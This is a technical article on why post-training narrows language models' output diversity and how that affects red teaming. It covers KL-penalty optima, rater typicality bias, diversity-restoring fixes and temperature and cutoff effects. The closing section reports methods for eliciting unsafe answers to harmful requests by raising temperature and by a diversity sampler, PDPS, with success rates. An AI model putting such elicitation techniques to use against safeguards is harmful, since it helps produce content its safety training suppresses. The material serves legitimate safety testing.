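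Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether the reasoning that Think models write before answering narrows their output. In their results, making the models skip this reasoning did not bring variety back on most tasks. Summaries were an exception, although the paper concludes that there were none. Without reasoning, the embedding distance between the final Think model's summaries of Reddit posts doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. The summaries also got much worse, winning 12.5% of comparisons with a reference summary instead of 38.2%, so some of the recovered variety may just reflect lower quality.

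### Fewer wrong answers, or right answers that are more alike

A model can become less varied because it stops making mistakes. If a base model gets a sum wrong in seven different ways and the post-trained model always gets it right, the drop in variety isn't a problem.

To separate this from other losses, Karouzos and colleagues took six tasks with checkable answers and measured the embedding distance between outputs twice, once over all 16 and once over only the correct ones. The distance over all outputs falls when the model makes fewer mistakes, but the distance over correct outputs falls only when the correct answers become more alike. On GSM8K, the base model got about 8.5 of 16 answers right, and these amounted to 1.7 effectively different answers. The final Think model got about 15 right, which amounted to 1.3.

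The split depends heavily on the task. The researchers attribute 83% of the loss to correct answers becoming more alike on IFEval, where a program checks whether the model followed formatting instructions. The share is 57% to 64% on maths, 38% on the short programs of MBPP and under 10% on HumanEval, another programming test. Their detailed results for the final Think model imply higher shares of about 95% on IFEval, 70% on maths and 65% on MBPP. The HumanEval figure is uncertain because the base model solved only 14% of those problems within 16 attempts, which leaves few correct answers to compare.

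For red teaming, the meaning of the split depends on the model's role. When the model is the generator, its correct outputs are usable test prompts, so the tester loses tests as those outputs become more alike. When the model is the target, its wrong answers are the failures the tester is looking for. Training is supposed to remove them, but it may only make them rarer. A wrong answer that drops from one draw in ten to one in a thousand will almost never appear among 16 outputs, so a study like this would count it as removed even though it would still reach users.

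Other results are worse for testers, because variety fell without any gain in accuracy. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, the base model was right 10.0% of the time and the final Think model 8.6%, while the effective number of different answers among the 16 samples fell from 3.8 to 1.5. On CRUXEval, where the model has to predict a program's output, accuracy was 16.4% before and 15.8% after, while the Vendi Score fell from 2.5 to 1.6. Removing wrong answers can't explain these losses, because there were about as many as before. A tester sampling the finished model would see roughly the same failure rate but a much narrower range of failing outputs. It is unknown whether the missing outputs belonged to other failure modes, because nobody sorted the errors by cause.

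The study also covers only one family of models at one fairly small size. The models' developers recommend a temperature of 1.0 for the base model, so using 0.6 for all the models probably made the base model look less varied than it normally is, and the usual gap may be wider. The Think and Instruct data differ in several ways, including the number of sources, the presence of reasoning and the kinds of task. The study can therefore show that the timing of the loss varies with the data, but not which property of the data matters. Six of the 15 tasks overlapped noticeably with the training data, though the same patterns appeared on the others.

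### Finished models compared with people

Developers rarely release every stage of a model, so most measurements cover only finished models. Zhang and colleagues used NoveltyBench to test 20 models from 2024 and early 2025 on 1,100 prompts that have many good answers, drawing 10 answers per prompt from each model at temperature 1. GPT-4o averaged 2.88 distinct answers out of 10, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 1.76. Eight of the researchers also wrote answers to 100 of the prompts, and their answers were more varied than those of most of the models, even though all eight worked or studied at the same university.

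Larger models in a family were often less varied. Gemma 2 gave 5.66 distinct answers with 2 billion parameters, 3.25 with 9 billion and 3.03 with 27 billion. Exceptions included GPT-4o, which was slightly more varied than GPT-4o mini. High variety was not always useful. Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters gave the most distinct answers of all (6.74) but scored only 2.81 out of 10 on a measure that also counts quality, well below the 4.63 scored by Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters. NoveltyBench doesn't compare these models with their base models, so it doesn't show how much of the sameness came from post-training.

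Newer evidence shows that post-trained models aren't always narrower than people. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, tested two small Gemma models and two small Qwen3.5 models, which Alibaba released in February 2026. They measured the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt match, and divided it by the same chance for people:

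$$R = \frac{\sum_a q(a)^2}{\sum_a p(a)^2}$$

Here *q(a)* is the model's probability of giving answer *a*, and *p(a)* is the share of people who give it. If people split evenly between two options, two people chosen at random give the same answer half the time. Two samples from a model that picks one option 90% of the time match 82% of the time, so *R* is 0.82/0.5 = 1.64. Values above 1 mean the model is less varied than people.

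On three large opinion surveys, three of the four models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, while Qwen3.5-2B was close to 1. Exact matches are too rare to count for programming problems, so the comparison there used the structure of the programs. Both Gemma models wrote less varied programs than people did, and both Qwen models wrote more varied ones. The four medians ranged from 0.74 to 1.64.

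The Qwen result is weaker than it looks, because the human programs were all accepted solutions, while the models' programs only had to be valid Python. Some of the models' extra variety may therefore come from programs that don't work, though these would still interest someone looking for failures. The comparison also leaves out the Qwen base models, which may have been even more varied.

A further experiment by Skobelev and colleagues is more useful for explaining the Olmo results. They trained these models further with SFT on human answers, and with enough examples, variety moved towards the human level from both above and below. On the surveys, all four models were within 10% of that level after roughly 3,000 examples. Too few examples could make things worse. For example, Qwen3.5-2B's ratio on one survey rose to 2.22 before coming back down. The researchers also prove that the gap in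 matching probability can't exceed the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the model's distribution is from the human one. So a model that learns its SFT examples well ends up about as varied as those examples. SFT doesn't inherently reduce variety, but the model won't be very varied if its examples come from two similar models.

### Losing the ability to answer differently on request

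The measurements above cover what a model produces when nobody asks for anything unusual. A tester can also ask the model for a different kind of attack, and a model whose default outputs vary little might still be able to produce one.

In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested whether training damages this ability too. They used multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions, in which each of two answers reflects one side of a cultural difference, such as individualism versus collectivism. In each run they trained a model to favour one side, then asked it new questions, first with no guidance and later with an instruction to answer from one side or the other. They ran SFT on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4. They also ran DPO on GPT-4.1 mini and RLHF on Llama 3.1.

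With SFT, the models chose the favoured side on nearly all new questions after training on a small fraction of the data. They also favoured that side on subjects absent from training and when answering in their own words. Under all three methods, the models became less able to take the other side when instructed as training went on, and a weaker penalty for moving away from the original model made this decline larger. The decline came later in free-form answers, and some models that no longer picked the other side's option could still argue for that side.

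In most of these failures, the model also failed to recognise which answer matched the requested side. Only a small share came from models that recognised the right answer but chose the other one. Further training on recognition questions alone restored much of the lost ability and left the models' default preferences mostly unchanged.

Dierking and colleagues deliberately trained on a one-sided signal and don't claim that their result describes deployed models. Commercial post-training mixes many goals, and developers usually want models to follow varied instructions. But a generator trained hard towards a single kind of output could lose variety in a similar way, and asking it for other kinds would then help less than a tester might expect.

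### Which stage costs most

The Olmo evidence suggests that SFT removes the most variety when its examples come from a few similar models. With broader examples, SFT leaves more variety, but preference optimisation then removes much more of it, so the final level is about the same. SFT still had the larger net loss in the Instruct line (38 points against 23), but that line inherited its low variety from Think and recovered part of what had been lost. SFT might have removed less variety than DPO if a developer had started from the base model and used only the broader examples, but nobody has published that run for Olmo 3.

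The Tulu versions of Llama fit this only roughly. SFT raised the average probability of the top hiding place by 22 to 26 percentage points and DPO raised it by 16 to 18, so both stages mattered. Reinforcement learning was the final stage in both families, and its average effect in the two full Olmo lines was 5 points or less in either direction. It can still reduce variety substantially on particular tasks. On school maths, where a program rewarded the right answer and the model already used one method more than others, reinforcement learning reduced the Instruct model's variety by 37% of the base model's level, nearly as much as the net loss from SFT (39%).

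## Why does training on preferences and rewards narrow a model's outputs?

Even a model that perfectly optimized the usual training objective would put nearly all its probability on a few outputs, unless the rewards for different outputs were almost equal or the penalty for moving away from the original model was large. Raters' preference for familiar text can narrow the range of outputs further.

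### The best possible model under a KL penalty

In RLHF, each output *y* earns a reward *r(y)*, and the KL penalty measures distance from a reference model, usually the SFT version. If π(*y*) is the trained model's probability of writing *y*, and π_ref(*y*) is the reference model's, training tries to maximise

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

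The best model turns out to be

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where *Z* is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, take logarithms and solve for the reward, which gives $r(y) = \beta\log(\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)) + \beta\log Z$. Putting that into the objective cancels the reference probabilities:

$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

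*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives the same identity. *Z* doesn't depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so π\* is the only optimum. DPO has the same optimum. Both methods therefore train the model to imitate π\*, and if π\* has little variety, better training only makes the model's outputs reach that low variety sooner.

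Dividing the formula for one output by the formula for another removes *Z*:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(a)-r(b)}{\beta}\right)$$

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) uses this ratio to explain why variety disappears. Suppose a generator can write three test prompts. A and B each earn a reward of 0.8, and C earns 0.9.

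| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Optimum at β = 1 | 59% | 30% | 11% |
| Optimum at β = 0.1 | 51% | 26% | 23% |
| Optimum at β = 0.05 | 37% | 18% | 45% |
| Optimum at β = 0.02 | 4% | 2% | 94% |
| Optimum at β = 0.01 | 0.03% | 0.01% | 99.96% |

A reward gap of 0.1 is enough to make A and B practically disappear, because the odds favoring the higher-reward output grow exponentially with the gap divided by β. A gap of 0.5 at β = 0.1 multiplies the odds by e⁵, or about 148, and so does a gap of 0.1 at β = 0.02. GX-Chen and colleagues give β = 0.001 as a common setting, at which a gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds by more than 10⁴³.

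A and B earn the same reward, so A stays twice as likely as B in every row, whatever the value of β. This matters most when a program checks the answers, because every correct answer then usually earns 1 and every wrong one 0. If a reference model gives one correct answer 15% of the time and another 1%, the first is still 15 times as likely as the second at the optimum.

Training also makes the rare answer more likely. The other 84% of outputs are wrong, and with a small β they lose nearly all their probability. The common answer rises to about 94% and the rare one to about 6%, so a tester looking for the rare answer would find it sooner after training. Equal rewards preserve any existing imbalance between good outputs but don't create one.

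### Why training can end up narrower than its optimum

In practice, models trained with equal rewards often do worse than this. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to answer with either 1 or 2, and rewarded both equally. Across several values of β and several random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up giving only one of the two answers. Most, but not all, settled on 1, which the base model preferred. The optimum can't explain a run that settles on 2, because when two answers earn equal rewards, the one the base model preferred stays more likely.

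Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation based on how training proceeds. They analyse a simple model that chooses directly among outcomes, and follow the gradient of the average reward without a KL penalty. The log-odds between outcomes *i* and *j* then change at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

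where *p* is an outcome's current probability and *a* is its advantage, meaning its reward minus the current average reward. Suppose two good outcomes have probabilities of 30% and 10%, both earn 1, and everything else earns 0. The average reward is 0.4, so both have an advantage of 0.6. But the common outcome gets a push of 0.18 and the rare one only 0.06, because the model samples the common one three times as often. The common outcome pulls ahead, which makes its next push larger still.

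The push weakens as bad outputs disappear, because the average reward approaches 1 and the advantages approach zero. A KL penalty also pulls the odds back towards the reference model's, though only weakly when β is small. Chance can determine which outcome gets ahead early, which would explain the runs that settled on 2.

### Raters who prefer familiar text

With human raters, equally good outputs may not earn equal rewards in the first place. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people prefer text that is familiar and easy to process, and that reward models learn this preference along with everything else. They call it typicality bias and write the learned reward as

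$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y) + \text{noise}$$

Here *r*_true is how good the output really is, and the base model's log-probability is a proxy for how typical the text is. If α is above zero, the more typical of two equally good answers gets a higher reward.

The researchers tested this on HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings of each answer's correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the answer that was more likely under a base model tended to have the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of about 0.07. Each extra standard deviation of typicality raised the odds of the higher rating by 42% to 47%.

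This is good evidence that raters favour typical answers, but weaker evidence that they do so *because* the answers are typical. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity or organisation, and the clearer one may also be more predictable. The problem is worse in a second check in *Verbalized Sampling*, where the researchers did not match the pairs of answers for quality at all. Across four preference datasets, five base models gave the preferred answer the higher probability in about 52% to 62% of pairs.

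Substituting the biased reward into the formula for the optimum gives

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Among equally good outputs, training raises the reference model's odds of one output over another to the power 1 + α/β. With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, the exponent is 6.7, so an output that was twice as likely as another becomes about 104 times as likely.

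That ratio is only illustrative, and real ones could be far smaller. The researchers estimated α from the average log-probability per token, but the exponent applies to the probability of the whole text. If raters respond to the average, α must be divided by the text's length in tokens. For two texts of 100 tokens, the exponent would then be about 1.06, which would raise odds of 2 to 1 to only 2.1 to 1. The measurement is therefore much stronger evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

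More preference data wouldn't remove the bias. Skobelev and colleagues point out that even a reward model that captured raters' preferences perfectly would also capture this bias.

### When majorities take over

Raters also disagree with each other, and the optimum doesn't preserve their disagreement. Reward models usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the share of raters who prefer *a* to *b* determines the reward gap between them. If that share is *p*, the gap is log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). At the optimum, the odds between two answers that the reference model finds equally likely are therefore

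$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove this for both RLHF and DPO, and say β is typically between 0.01 and 0.1. When 80% of raters prefer one answer and β is 0.1, the odds of 4 to 1 are raised to the tenth power, and the model gives the majority's answer 99.9999% of the time. A majority of 55% becomes 88%, and 60% becomes 98%. They give the example of a geometry problem for which 60% of the preferred solutions use one method and 40% use another. If only the less popular method works, a model trained this way may keep trying the wrong one.

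At β = 1 this formula reproduces the raters' split exactly, but only because the reference model gives both answers equal probability. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) studied unequal probabilities in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. If 70% of people prefer apples to oranges and the reference model picks apples 80% of the time, the trained model picks them 90% of the time. If the reference model picks apples only 1% of the time, the trained model picks them about 2% of the time, even though most people prefer them. In the extreme case, which Xiao and colleagues call preference collapse, the reference model is so lopsided that the trained model almost never gives one of the answers. This happens even with a perfect reward model, and replacing the KL divergence with others from the same family doesn't prevent it.

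To test whether reference models are that lopsided, the researchers drew pairs of answers from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. The reference model very often favored one answer in a pair almost completely over the other, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. The researchers suspect that length is partly responsible, since longer texts have much lower probabilities. But even a model with varied outputs can give two particular long texts very different probabilities. The result shows that the reference model can dominate a comparison between two texts. It is weaker evidence about how often the trained model would express each opinion, because the same opinion can be worded in many ways.

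### What a KL penalty does and doesn't prevent

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, but only in the weak sense that the optimum gives some probability to every output the reference model can produce. This is compatible with the narrowing described above. In the example with 80% of raters on one side, the minority's answer has a probability of about one in a million, so a tester would need about three million draws for a 95% chance of seeing it.

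The penalty is more useful for keeping the text readable. Xiao and colleagues trained OPT-1.3B with a term that rewards spread-out probabilities in place of the reference model. The model spread its probability over meaningless text, and its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens it chooses among at each step, was 2,344, compared with about 7 for ordinary RLHF.

In theory, a larger β also restores variety, because it moves the optimum back towards the reference model. But it brings back the reference model's bad outputs too, and a good output that is rare in the reference model stays just as rare relative to other equally good ones. In practice, a larger β may not even restore variety, since the summaries in Kirk and colleagues' experiments became more alike under a larger penalty. So the formula for the optimum doesn't fully describe what training produces.

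GX-Chen and colleagues show that switching from reverse to forward KL divergence changes the optimum but still preserves the reference model's odds between equally rewarded outputs. The switch is another common suggestion because people often describe forward KL as covering every mode and reverse KL as seeking one.

### Which explanation fits which loss

The objective, the raters and the training data can all reduce variety, but they act at different stages. SFT has no reward and no raters comparing answers, so the choice of examples is the best explanation for the large drops in variety during Olmo 3's SFT stages.

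Preference optimisation narrows outputs through both its objective and its labels. The objective amplifies any reward gap, and typicality bias in the labels adds a gap that always favours text already likely under the model. Even without any bias, DPO and RLHF would turn real differences in quality, or a slight majority among raters, into near certainty. The objective seems to me the more important cause, but only in the sense that a small KL penalty weight β does harm even when the reward is unbiased, and a large β keeps a biased reward from doing much harm.

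Typicality bias can't explain lost variety when a program checks the answers, because no rater is involved. Such training still often favours the first attempt over variety. *SAGE* (Lee, Kang and Hwang, 2026) reports that studies find it reliably improves accuracy on a single attempt, but often not by as much when the model gets many attempts. The feedback loop that Sinha and colleagues describe fits this pattern well. It also fits the Instruct version of Olmo 3, whose reinforcement learning stage sharply reduced variety on school maths.

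The combined effect can be very large. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) covers prompts that call for an even choice among several options. More than 94% of calls returned the same option, and for some prompts the gap in raw scores exceeded 14, which corresponds to odds of over a million to one. At β = 0.1, a reward gap of 1.4 would be enough to turn even odds into odds like these. The paper links the problem to instruction-following post-training, which usually includes both SFT and preference optimisation, so the result doesn't show which of them caused it.

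### Rescaling the rewards

If the optimum is the problem, developers can change the rewards so that a more varied model is optimal. Two outputs are equally likely at the optimum when the rarer one's extra reward equals β times the difference in their reference log-probabilities. GX-Chen and colleagues built a method on this condition, called Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). In each batch of samples, it works as follows:

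- Choose a reward threshold above which an output counts as good.
- Among the good outputs, take the one that the reference model finds most likely as the anchor, *z*.
- Replace each good output's reward with $r(z) + \beta\,(\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(z) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$, and leave all other rewards alone.

In the earlier example with correct answers at 15% and 1%, the rare answer would get a bonus of 0.1 × log 15 ≈ 0.27 at β = 0.1, which is just enough to cancel the common answer's 15-to-1 advantage.

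On the task with answers 1 and 2, the model in many MARA runs learned to give both about equally often without becoming less accurate. The results on open-ended questions are more mixed. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B on real user prompts with MARA and with two standard reinforcement learning methods, GRPO and RLOO.

| | Distinct answers | Embedding-based variety | Reward from a separate model |
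|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.01 | 0.220 | 1.17 |
| GRPO | 3.96 | 0.193 | 1.32 |
| RLOO | 3.88 | 0.192 | 1.28 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 4.14 | 0.186 | 1.45 |
| MARA, forward KL | 4.62 | 0.193 | 1.60 |

The forward version gave the most distinct answers and earned the highest reward, although the standard errors on the counts of distinct answers are about 0.25. Neither version recovered the variety in meaning that embeddings measure. In a drug-design test, MARA found slightly more high-scoring molecules than the usual method (6,834 against 6,569), but they covered no more structurally distinct groups (59 against 67). This makes sense because MARA evens out the probabilities of individual outputs and doesn't account for which of them are alike, so a kind of attack with a thousand good wordings would still get far more probability than a kind with ten.

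Sinha and colleagues instead divide each reward by how often its outcome appears in the current group of samples, so common outcomes earn less per sample. On a two-dimensional grid with four equally good regions, ordinary GRPO put most of its probability on one region, while their version covered all four and ended up about a ninth as far from the ideal distribution. On a four-dimensional grid, the improvement was only about 30%. To use this method on text, someone has to decide which outputs count as the same outcome, just as testers have to decide which failures count as the same failure mode. In *Density-Aware Reward Scaling*, Shekhawat, Sinha and colleagues (2026) extend the idea to outcomes without clear categories. They divide each reward by how crowded the outcome's neighbourhood is, and report more varied prompts and pictures in image generation.

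### Separating variety from closeness to the reference model

The KL penalty combines two things. It rewards entropy, which measures how spread out the model's own probabilities are, and it charges for cross-entropy, which is high when the model writes text that the reference model finds unlikely. Both have the same weight, β. Slocum and colleagues give entropy its own weight, here written η:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi[r(y)] + \eta\,H(\pi) - \beta\,H(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

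The optimal distribution is then the ordinary optimum raised to the power β/η and rescaled so that its probabilities sum to 1. In the example with 80% of raters on one side and β = 0.1, setting η to 0.2 lowers the odds from about a million to one to about a thousand to one, and setting it to 1 returns them to 4 to 1. This resembles raising the temperature, except that it acts on the probabilities of whole texts, so the best text remains the most likely.

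The researchers trained a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters this way and compared it with DPO at raised temperatures. They plotted three measures of quality against three of diversity, and their method gave the better trade-off in all nine combinations. It gave the better trade-off in six when DPO could also use cutoffs such as top-p and min-p. On the hardest school maths problems, it beat standard DPO by 10% when each model had 128 attempts, and it matched DPO's 128-attempt result with 84. Standard DPO did better on easy and medium problems, and with a single attempt.

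Very large values of η reduced quality. Slocum and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the labels are noisy. In the dataset they used, raters disagree on about 37% of pairs. Much of that disagreement may be random error, and if so, amplifying the majority preference removes mistakes. Xiao and colleagues also reward entropy, but use the reference model to penalise unlikely text. On their own measure, the gap between the trained model's preferences and the reward model's shrank by 29% for Llama-2-7B and 41% for OPT-1.3B.

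### Fine-tuning on answers that differ

Another fix changes the training examples and keeps the same objective. In *Don't Repeat Yourself*, Fithian, Skobelev and Han (2026) have a model solve each problem five times in a row, showing it all its earlier attempts and asking for something different each time. They then use SFT to train the model to give each of the five solutions when prompted with only the problem. They don't check whether the solutions are correct. The method, DRY-SFT, teaches the model to produce by default the variety it could previously produce only when shown its earlier attempts.

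They tested it on Qwen3-4B-Instruct with three sets of programming problems, drawing 200 solutions to each problem.

| | First attempt, before | First attempt, after | Within 100 attempts, before | Within 100 attempts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 75.7% | 73.5% | 85.1% | 96.0% |
| MBPP+ | 66.5% | 64.8% | 74.9% | 87.4% |
| DS-1000 | 35.7% | 29.3% | 50.7% | 63.2% |

First-attempt accuracy fell by about two percentage points on two of the sets and by more than six on DS-1000. The trained model overtook the original within two or three attempts. It also solved 244 of the 600 problems that the original had failed 200 times, while the original solved only 37 that the trained model missed.

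A control experiment shows that the variety of the examples caused the gains. When the researchers trained the same model on five solutions it had written independently, the share of problems solved within 100 attempts changed by +0.7, +1.8 and −3.4 points. The gains from varied examples also held on problems left out of training, and the correct programs differed much more in structure. Across nine open models, those whose programs varied least before training tended to gain the most, which is encouraging for testers whose generator has narrowed badly.

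Worse performance on the first attempt matters if developers deploy the same model to users, but much less if they train a separate copy to write tests, because a judge checks every output. No one has yet tested whether the method would uncover more failure modes. Programming problems have a reliable check for success, and a new solution to one isn't necessarily a new way to make another model fail.

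## Can temperature, decoding rules or prompts bring the missing outputs back?

Many testers can't retrain a generator because they don't have access to its weights. They can only write prompts and set the temperature, so they need to know how much lost variety those controls can restore. *PRISM* (2026) points out that post-training data and learned weights also reduce variety, and no decoding setting changes the weights. A setting can still make an output more common if the model already assigns it some probability.

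### What temperature does to the odds

Dividing every raw score by *T* raises the odds between any two tokens to the power 1/*T*:

$$\frac{P_T(a)}{P_T(b)} = \left(\frac{P_1(a)}{P_1(b)}\right)^{1/T}$$

Suppose that at *T* = 1 a generator is 900 times as likely to start a test prompt with a token that leads to a familiar attack as with one that leads to an unfamiliar attack. At *T* = 0.6, the low end of the usual defaults, the odds become about 84,000 to 1. At *T* = 1.5 they fall to 93 to 1. If these were the only two tokens, a 95% chance of seeing the unfamiliar attack would take about 2,700 draws at *T* = 1, 250,000 at 0.6 and 280 at 1.5. A tester whose software defaults to 0.6 can therefore find unfamiliar attacks in far fewer draws by setting the temperature back to 1.

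Raising the temperature above 1 is riskier because a model's vocabulary can contain 100,000 tokens or more, and most of them make no sense at any given point. Suppose 100,000 invalid tokens together have 1% of the probability at *T* = 1, and the two attack tokens split the other 99% at 900 to 1. The last column gives the chance that the generator picks the unfamiliar token and then avoids invalid tokens for 19 more steps, assuming the invalid tokens' total probability is the same at each step.

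| Temperature | Familiar token | Unfamiliar token | All invalid tokens | Unfamiliar token, then 19 valid ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 99.999% | 0.0012% | practically none | 0.0012% |
| 1.0 | 98.9% | 0.11% | 1.0% | 0.09% |
| 1.2 | 86.8% | 0.30% | 12.9% | 0.02% |
| 1.5 | 31.4% | 0.34% | 68.2% | practically none |
| 2.0 | 3.0% | 0.10% | 96.9% | practically none |

Raising the temperature triples the chance of the unfamiliar token, but it raises the chance of nonsense much more, and nonsense can appear at every later step. The complete unfamiliar attack is therefore most likely near *T* = 1. Real models have far fewer plausible mistakes at some steps than at others, so a moderate increase in temperature can still help. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) reports that, in tests on school maths problems, ordinary sampling was most likely to find a right answer within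 ten attempts when the temperature was 1.2.

Raising the generator's temperature does no harm as long as its prompts remain usable, but raising the target's temperature changes the system under test. If a failure depends on a choice with odds of 93 to 1 against it at *T* = 1.5, the odds are 84,000 to 1 in a product that runs at 0.6, and a cutoff in the product may exclude the failure completely. A tester who can see the target's probabilities can calculate how likely the failing text is at the product's settings.

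### Valid tokens far down the ranking

*Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces the loss of variety in 14 models to poor order calibration and poor shape calibration in their next-token probabilities. A model with good order calibration ranks every token that can lead to a valid answer above every token that can't. A model with good shape calibration also gives each token probability in proportion to the number of valid answers it can lead to. A cutoff such as top-p or min-p depends on good order calibration, because it keeps the highest-ranked tokens and drops the rest.

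The researchers tested order by taking an open-ended request with a partly written answer and forcing the model to continue with a particular token. The model then finished the answer by greedy decoding, and a judge model scored it for grammar, meaning and overall quality. If the scores passed 9 out of 10, the token counted as valid. Repeating this for many tokens showed where the valid ones ranked.

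Tokens that led to good stories were scattered far down the model's ranking. In one case, Qwen3.5-35B had to continue a story that began with "In". The tokens ranked 35,007th and 42,273rd, "Darth" and "cartoons", both led to stories that scored 10. The token ranked 208th produced the misspelling "Ineeded" and a story that scored 7. A cutoff loose enough to keep "cartoons" would also let in thousands of tokens that spoil the text.

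The researchers then followed 100 candidate tokens at each of three successive steps, which makes a million branches. They did this ten times with random requests and starting points. For each step they found the best possible trade-off between precision (the share of kept tokens that are valid) and recall (the share of valid continuations still reachable). Even an ideal cutoff, adjusted at every step, could raise one only by lowering the other, and the trade-off got worse with each step. Larger models did only slightly better.

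The judge agreed with human labels on 81% of 100 texts, so some tokens are probably mislabeled. The standard for a valid token is also stricter than a red teamer needs. A spelling mistake or a foreign word can make a token invalid, but a prompt with a spelling mistake can still expose a failure. The trade-off is therefore probably milder for test prompts than in this experiment.

### How small losses add up

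Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove that these losses compound. Suppose a text has *m* hard steps, where any cutoff strict enough that almost all the tokens it keeps are valid also discards at least a fixed share of the valid continuations. If a cutoff rule nearly always produces valid text, the share of valid texts it can reach then shrinks exponentially with *m*.

The proof uses the fact that the chance that a whole text is valid is a product with one factor per step, so it stays near 1 only if nearly every factor does. The rule can therefore use loose cutoffs at only a few hard steps. At all the others it must be strict, which discards some valid continuations. If each strict step discards 10% of them, 50 such steps leave only 0.5% of the valid texts reachable. The argument applies to any rule that keeps the top-ranked continuations, however it chooses the cutoff.

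Without a cutoff, every text remains possible, but poor shape can make most texts very rare. A second theorem covers this case, assuming that the model ranks all valid tokens first and that probability falls by a constant factor *q* from each rank to the next. At a step with two valid tokens, their combined probability is 1 − *q*². Limiting invalid tokens to 1% therefore requires *q* = 0.1, which makes the first valid token ten times as likely as the second. By the researchers' entropy measure, this is equivalent to about 1.36 equally likely choices instead of 2. Ten such steps leave about 2% of the possible variety. As the required validity approaches 100%, the bound on variety at least halves with each step that offers a choice.

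Real probabilities don't fall off this neatly, and the researchers treat the assumption as a convenience. They also tested shape on tasks where they could list every valid answer and compute its exact probability, such as naming a random US state or writing a few random digits. On the digit task, longer sequences had a worse trade-off between validity and variety, as the theorem predicts. On the state task, they set the cutoff for Llama 3.1 8B to keep as many tokens as were valid at each step, without specifying which ones. With a suitable temperature, the model produced only valid states, and produced them evenly. It had therefore ranked valid tokens above invalid ones, and standard cutoffs failed because they kept the wrong number of tokens. When the digits also had to satisfy a condition on their sum, even this cutoff fell short, so the ranking was also a problem.

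In another test, the sampler could choose the first two tokens of each answer only from those the judge had approved. The mean embedding distance between answers was 0.40, compared with 0.33 for the best top-k setting (which keeps a fixed number of tokens), 0.29 for min-p and 0.25 for top-p. The results varied by more than 0.1 in either direction, so the lead over top-k is modest. But the filter acted on only two tokens, and the extra variety came from continuations the model could already write. The drawback is the extra computation, since the judge had to score a completed answer for every candidate token.

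### More varied answers to harmful requests

Extra randomness does help testers find unsafe answers. *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models* tested Qwen2.5-7B on 100 harmful requests from each of four benchmarks, with 64 answers per request. The share of requests with at least one unsafe answer rose steadily with higher temperatures and looser top-p cutoffs. An unsafe answer often diverges from a refusal in its first few words, so one or two unlikely tokens may be enough to start it, and the model can then continue fluently. This would explain why raising the temperature works better here than in the 20-token example above.

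The study also compares ordinary sampling with two other methods. Diverse beam search extends several texts in parallel and penalises them for choosing the same tokens. PDPS, the study's own sampler, favours answers that differ in meaning. The table gives the share of requests with at least one unsafe answer, averaged across four models and the four benchmarks.

| | 16 answers | 64 answers | 1,024 answers |
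|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 45% | 70% | 96.5% |
| Diverse beam search | 43% | 61% | not tested |
| PDPS | 83% | 96% | not tested |

PDPS found almost as much with 64 answers as ordinary sampling did with 1,024. The comparison at 64 answers favors PDPS, because it also writes many partial answers that it later discards. PDPS took 8% to 29% as long as drawing all 1,024 ordinary answers, which is enough time for ordinary sampling to produce roughly 80 to 300. PDPS still has an advantage when people must read every answer, because it gives them far fewer to read. Diverse beam search did worse than ordinary sampling on average, so forcing texts to differ word by word is not enough.

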